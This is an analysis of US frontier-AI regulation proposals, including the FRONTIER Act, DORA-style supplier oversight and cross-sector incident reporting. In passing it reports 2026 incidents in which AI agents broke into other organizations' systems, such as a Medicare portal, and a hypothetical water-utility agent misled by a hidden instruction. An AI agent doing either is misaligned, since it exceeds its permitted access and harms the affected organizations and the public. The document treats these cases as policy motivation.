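Calls for a central regulator go back to the first widely used chatbots. When GPT-4 was new, companies such as NVIDIA and IBM held that existing regulators could each handle AI in their own industry. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued that this approach would miss misuse across many fields, very fast progress, and systems that evade control. It proposed a central regulator whose requirements would grow stricter as models became more capable. The 2026 incidents make its argument look stronger, since no industry regulator was responsible for the OpenAI agents that broke into other organizations' computers.

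Supporters disagree about who should check the developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the government should check them at first, because no independent private market for such checks exists yet. Approved private firms could take over gradually, but the government would keep the power to act. The group also wants a defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model in the most serious cases.

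A central evaluator without enough power or staff might achieve little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposal to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST office that tests AI models, evaluate each new model before release. The center couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on the center's ability to keep up. The institute adds that, with roughly five leading developers to assess, government staff might be faster and more independent than a private evaluation industry built from scratch.

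### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies according to how much they spend on AI research. They estimate that five to ten American firms work on the most advanced models. They think the rules should mainly help the government and the public learn what the risks are, but they don't propose particular duties.

One argument for basing a threshold on a company's spending rather than on computing power is that computing power is hard to measure. If a developer uses one model to write training data for another, it isn't obvious whether the computing behind that data counts. If a training run crashes and restarts, the same work might count once or twice. Different states could answer these questions differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. A company's spending is easier to check and changes more slowly than its technology.

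Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a threshold based directly on dangerous abilities would also give developers a reason not to look for them, because finding one would bring the developer under regulation. Rules that examine each model separately could miss risks that come from combining models, such as pairing a skilled autonomous agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology with a weak model that has it.

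Company-based rules can also miss dangerous models, because a company that spends less than the threshold could still release one. It might train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which costs far less than starting from scratch. The rules would also do little about a foreign developer with no American business. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want company-based rules to be the only ones, and a legislature could let the regulator bring individual models under the rules, as the EU's AI Office can.

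### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

The bipartisan proposal that has gone furthest in this direction is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft published on June 4, 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also require independent audits and protect whistleblowers (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *US Federal*). It would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

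In return, the draft would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. This preemption, or federal override of state law, drew most of the criticism. Roll Call quoted Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling it a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from responding to new harms. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework for advanced AI yet proposed, but judged that preemption would make the draft do more harm than good.

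Obernolte and Trahan defended a single framework in an article for Bloomberg Government, saying it would give the United States more influence over international standards. They described the draft as the start of a conversation and made substantial changes in the next version.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 the same two sponsors introduced the part about advanced models as a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, H.R. 9925) would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security with power to write rules for developers. That would be a new federal rulemaking office for AI, which the White House told Congress in March not to create.

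The duties build up in three tiers. Companies in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers to its left:

| | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or started to | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revenue over the past 36 months | Any | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the past 36 months | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
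| Main added duties | A public report on each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours | A public safety framework, an annual outside audit, registration, and regular summaries of risks from using its own models | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The thresholds combine model-based and company-based regulation, but they don't follow Ball and Ramakrishnan's advice closely. The safety framework covers only models above 10^26 operations, so a small but capable model would not be covered even if a very large company made it. The revenue test also leaves a gap. A start-up that had raised and spent $5 billion without selling anything would stay in the lowest tier. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

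The independent verifiers would go further than California's law, which mainly holds developers to their own promises. A verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough by asking whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this test could allow a model with a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage if its expected benefits were $500 billion, because the expected loss would be $100 billion.

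Developers would choose their verifiers, which creates a conflict of interest. The bill addresses this by licensing verifiers, setting rules on their independence, and revoking their licenses if the models they approved turn out to be inadequately protected. Verifiers would send their reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. But they would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a disaster involving a model they had assessed, which removes one reason to be careful.

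### Emergency orders and state laws

The FRONTIER Act would give its strongest power to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals if the secretary finds that the danger continues. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

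No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a developer's model on that ground. Security agencies would then have to go through a public department, with written reasons, a hearing and court review. Trahan told a September meeting that the bill would put AI safety "out in the open" instead of inside the national security agencies, Roll Call reported. This would answer much of the criticism of the secret reviews that VandeHei described. But the government would act more slowly if security officials had alarming evidence and the commerce secretary wasn't persuaded.

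The preemption is narrower than in the June draft. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure, audits or incident reports concerning catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the recent California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Colorado's law on decisions about jobs and loans would probably survive, as would rules on how organizations use AI. But the new clause has no end date, and the draft's would have expired after three years.

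The change won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside auditing of AI developers, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption, according to Capitol Releases. AVERI's work gives it an obvious reason to favor the bill's audits. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, emphasized in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill leaves smaller companies alone.

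### What the elections changed

Other bills would give the central role to different agencies. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar but hadn't released it by mid-September. Two House Democrats introduced the Sectoral AI Governance Act in June, and LegiScan's *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026* (2026) lists no step beyond its referral to committees.

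The House had made little progress by the autumn. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on that bill after its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse. The change will strengthen Democratic committee leaders such as Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, who wants independent testing and opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. But President Trump can still veto a bill, and in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A law creating a new AI regulator looks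 more likely than it did before the elections, but passing one still looks difficult.

### Following the work to the supplier

Regulators already share responsibility in several ways that don't depend on a new AI agency. Under the US Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank hires another company to process its payments or run its computers, bank regulators can examine that work as if the bank were doing it itself. The bank must tell its regulator about such a contract within 30 days.

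Congress gave the credit union regulator similar authority to prepare for the year 2000 computer problem, then let it lapse at the end of 2001. When ransomware at a cloud company disrupted about 60 credit unions in November 2023, the regulator had no power to examine the company.

Examinations don't guarantee good security. Thieves stole about $13 million in 2011 through FIS, a company that processes payments for banks, and examiners found serious weaknesses there more than a year later. But regulators passed the findings on to the banks that used FIS, and a single bank would have struggled to get that information.

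The act probably covers a vendor that sells a bank an AI agent. It is less clear whether examiners could also inspect the developer whose model the vendor uses, because the developer may have no contract with the bank. Congress could give EPA a similar power over companies that serve water utilities. That power would cover the contractors whose modems played a part in the July 2026 attacks, though EPA would need staff to use it.

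### Direct oversight of critical suppliers

DORA, an EU law for the financial industry, created a way to supervise suppliers that the whole industry depends on. Since January 2025, financial firms have had to keep a register of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors. EU authorities combine the registers to see which suppliers would be hardest to do without, and they named the first 19 in November 2025. One authority leads the oversight of each supplier, so Amazon's cloud business, for example, doesn't have to deal separately with every country's banking supervisor.

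The lead authority can inspect a supplier and recommend changes, but it has limited power to compel the supplier to comply. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, or a maximum of about $100 million for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. A supplier can decline a recommendation if it explains why, although national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using that supplier.

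DORA is too new to show whether this oversight prevents failures. The first list consisted mostly of cloud, data, telecommunications and technology services companies, and didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. DORA's registers may be its most useful part. If financial firms record the model behind each product, authorities can count how many firms depend on the same model, which no American regulator can do. The registers cover only finance, but a central authority could collect the same information from every critical infrastructure sector.

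### One report for several regulators

DORA also lets a bank report a major technology incident once, to its own supervisor, which passes the report to the EU's financial authorities and the national cybersecurity authorities that need it. The bank then doesn't have to report the incident again under the EU's general cybersecurity law. If customers' personal data has leaked, the bank still has to report separately to the data protection authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for all of these reports.

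U.S. agencies share incident reporting only in some areas. TSA's orders require pipeline operators to report incidents to CISA, which shares the reports with TSA, and an Energy Department form meets two sets of reporting requirements for some power grid incidents. The broader effort under CIRCIA has been slow because many agencies must agree on what counts as an incident.

A single report seems to work when one authority clearly receives it and has a duty to pass it on. For AI, the report would need to name the underlying model and its version, so that authorities could connect failures in different industries.

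### A common minimum

American rules on medical and behavioral research show how several agencies can share a minimum standard. In 1991, 15 federal departments and agencies adopted the Common Rule, an identical text that protects people who take part in studies. Each agency enforces the rule for the research it funds or conducts, and can add protections. The health department, for example, has extra rules for studies involving children or prisoners.

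The arrangement has lasted 35 years, so separate regulators can work under a common text. It has also been slow to change. The government started revising the rule in 2011, finished in 2017 and required general compliance from 2019. The Food and Drug Administration kept its own version for drug and device trials, so some studies still have to follow both.

A common minimum standard for AI would have to avoid technical detail that quickly goes out of date. It could require any critical infrastructure operator to list its AI systems, know which models those systems use, report serious failures and be able to run without the systems. A bank supervisor could then add rules on payments, and the EPA could limit what an AI agent may do to a pump. NIST's planned profile could supply much of the wording, but regulators would have to make it binding.

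### Two designs, three problems

There are two realistic ways to combine these methods. A central body could regulate developers while sector regulators regulate the organizations that use AI. Or sector regulators could do all the regulating, helped by a coordinator that collects their reports and proposes common rules but can't give orders. Neither arrangement would help much with water unless Congress gave EPA clear authority over utilities' computers, so this section assumes that it has.

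| Problem | Who would probably know first | Who could order a fix with a central body for developers | Who could order a fix with only a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water utility's agent cuts off a pump by mistake | The utility's operators | EPA for the utility's settings, the central body for the model | EPA for the utility's settings, nobody for the model |
| A widely used model has a flaw | The developer, or whoever combines incident reports | The central body | Nobody, though regulators could tell their own companies to stop using the model |
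| An outsider uses a model to attack a utility | The developer, if it is monitoring, or the victim | The central body for the developer's safeguards, EPA for the utility's defenses | EPA for the utility's defenses |

If the utility's agent mistook a contractor's repair for an attack and cut the connection to a pump, the first fix would be local. The operators would see the pressure fall and switch to manual control. EPA could then order utilities to allow such agents only to send alerts. Both designs would handle this equally well, and most mistakes with AI products may be of this kind.

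If the cause was a hidden instruction that the model should have ignored, the central body could make the developer fix the model or warn everyone who uses it. But the vendor that gave the agent too much access neither trained the model nor runs a water system, so a law that covers only developers and deployers could leave it without a regulator. Giving EPA the kind of power that bank regulators have over suppliers would close the gap for water, though a vendor that sells to ten industries might then face ten examiners. DORA's solution, a single lead authority for each important supplier, would suit that vendor better.

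### A flaw that nobody notices alone

A flaw in a widely used model is the hardest case for sector regulators. Suppose ten regulators each receive about 20 reports of AI problems in an ordinary month, and an update to a popular model causes four extra reports in every sector. No regulator would be alarmed by 24 reports, since chance alone would produce at least that many about one month in five.

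Someone who saw all ten sets of reports would count 240 instead of the usual 200, which would happen by chance only about one month in 300. If the reports also named the model, and that model normally accounted for a quarter of them, its count would rise from 50 to 90, which would almost never happen by chance.

This is the best argument for a coordinator, because a coordinator would need only the reports and the power to require that each one name the model. It could exist without a new regulator for developers, and it might spot the problem before the developer did. The example assumes that companies notice the mistakes, know which model they are using and report honestly, but many wouldn't notice, and today many couldn't name the model.

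The coordinator would then have to ask the developer to fix the flaw. Developers often would, since a bad model loses customers. If one refused or took too long, sector regulators could tell the companies they oversee to stop using the model, but that would disrupt thousands of organizations over one company's fault. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could investigate the developer, but that would normally take much longer than repairing the model.

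The National Cyber Director's stalled effort to streamline cybersecurity rules is a discouraging precedent for an AI coordinator. Collecting reports is a smaller job than rewriting other agencies' rules, so the coordinator might do better, but it would still depend on regulators' cooperation.

The central body in the FRONTIER Act wouldn't solve this problem either. Its incident reports and emergency orders cover catastrophic risks, stolen models, loss of control and similar dangers. A model that gave slightly wrong maintenance advice to hundreds of utilities would probably fall outside them all. The narrow scope lets a small office concentrate on the worst dangers and gives the bill a better chance of passing. But to deal with correlated failures, a central body would need the power to order the repair of serious faults that are not catastrophes.

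### Misuse from outside

As at Monterrey, the developer may have the first evidence that an outsider is using its model to attack a utility. A central body could require developers to watch for such misuse, close the accounts involved and warn the likely target, while a coordinator could only ask them to. Neither could do much if the attacker had downloaded the model and was running it on a private computer, although the central body could have set conditions before the model's release.

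EPA could require better defenses under either design, but utilities also need warnings, and current proposals do little to provide them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would report an incident to the under secretary, and state attorneys general could sign up to receive copies. The bill's reporting section doesn't mention EPA, bank supervisors or other sector regulators, and it requires the under secretary to allow access only to staff who need to know.

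The bill counts loss of control over a model as an incident but doesn't define the term, so OpenAI might have had to report the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. Even if it had, the report would have gone to the Department of Commerce, and Services Australia would have depended on someone there to pass it on. Congress could fix this with a small change, requiring the developer to tell the victim directly and the under secretary to alert the regulator of the victim's industry.
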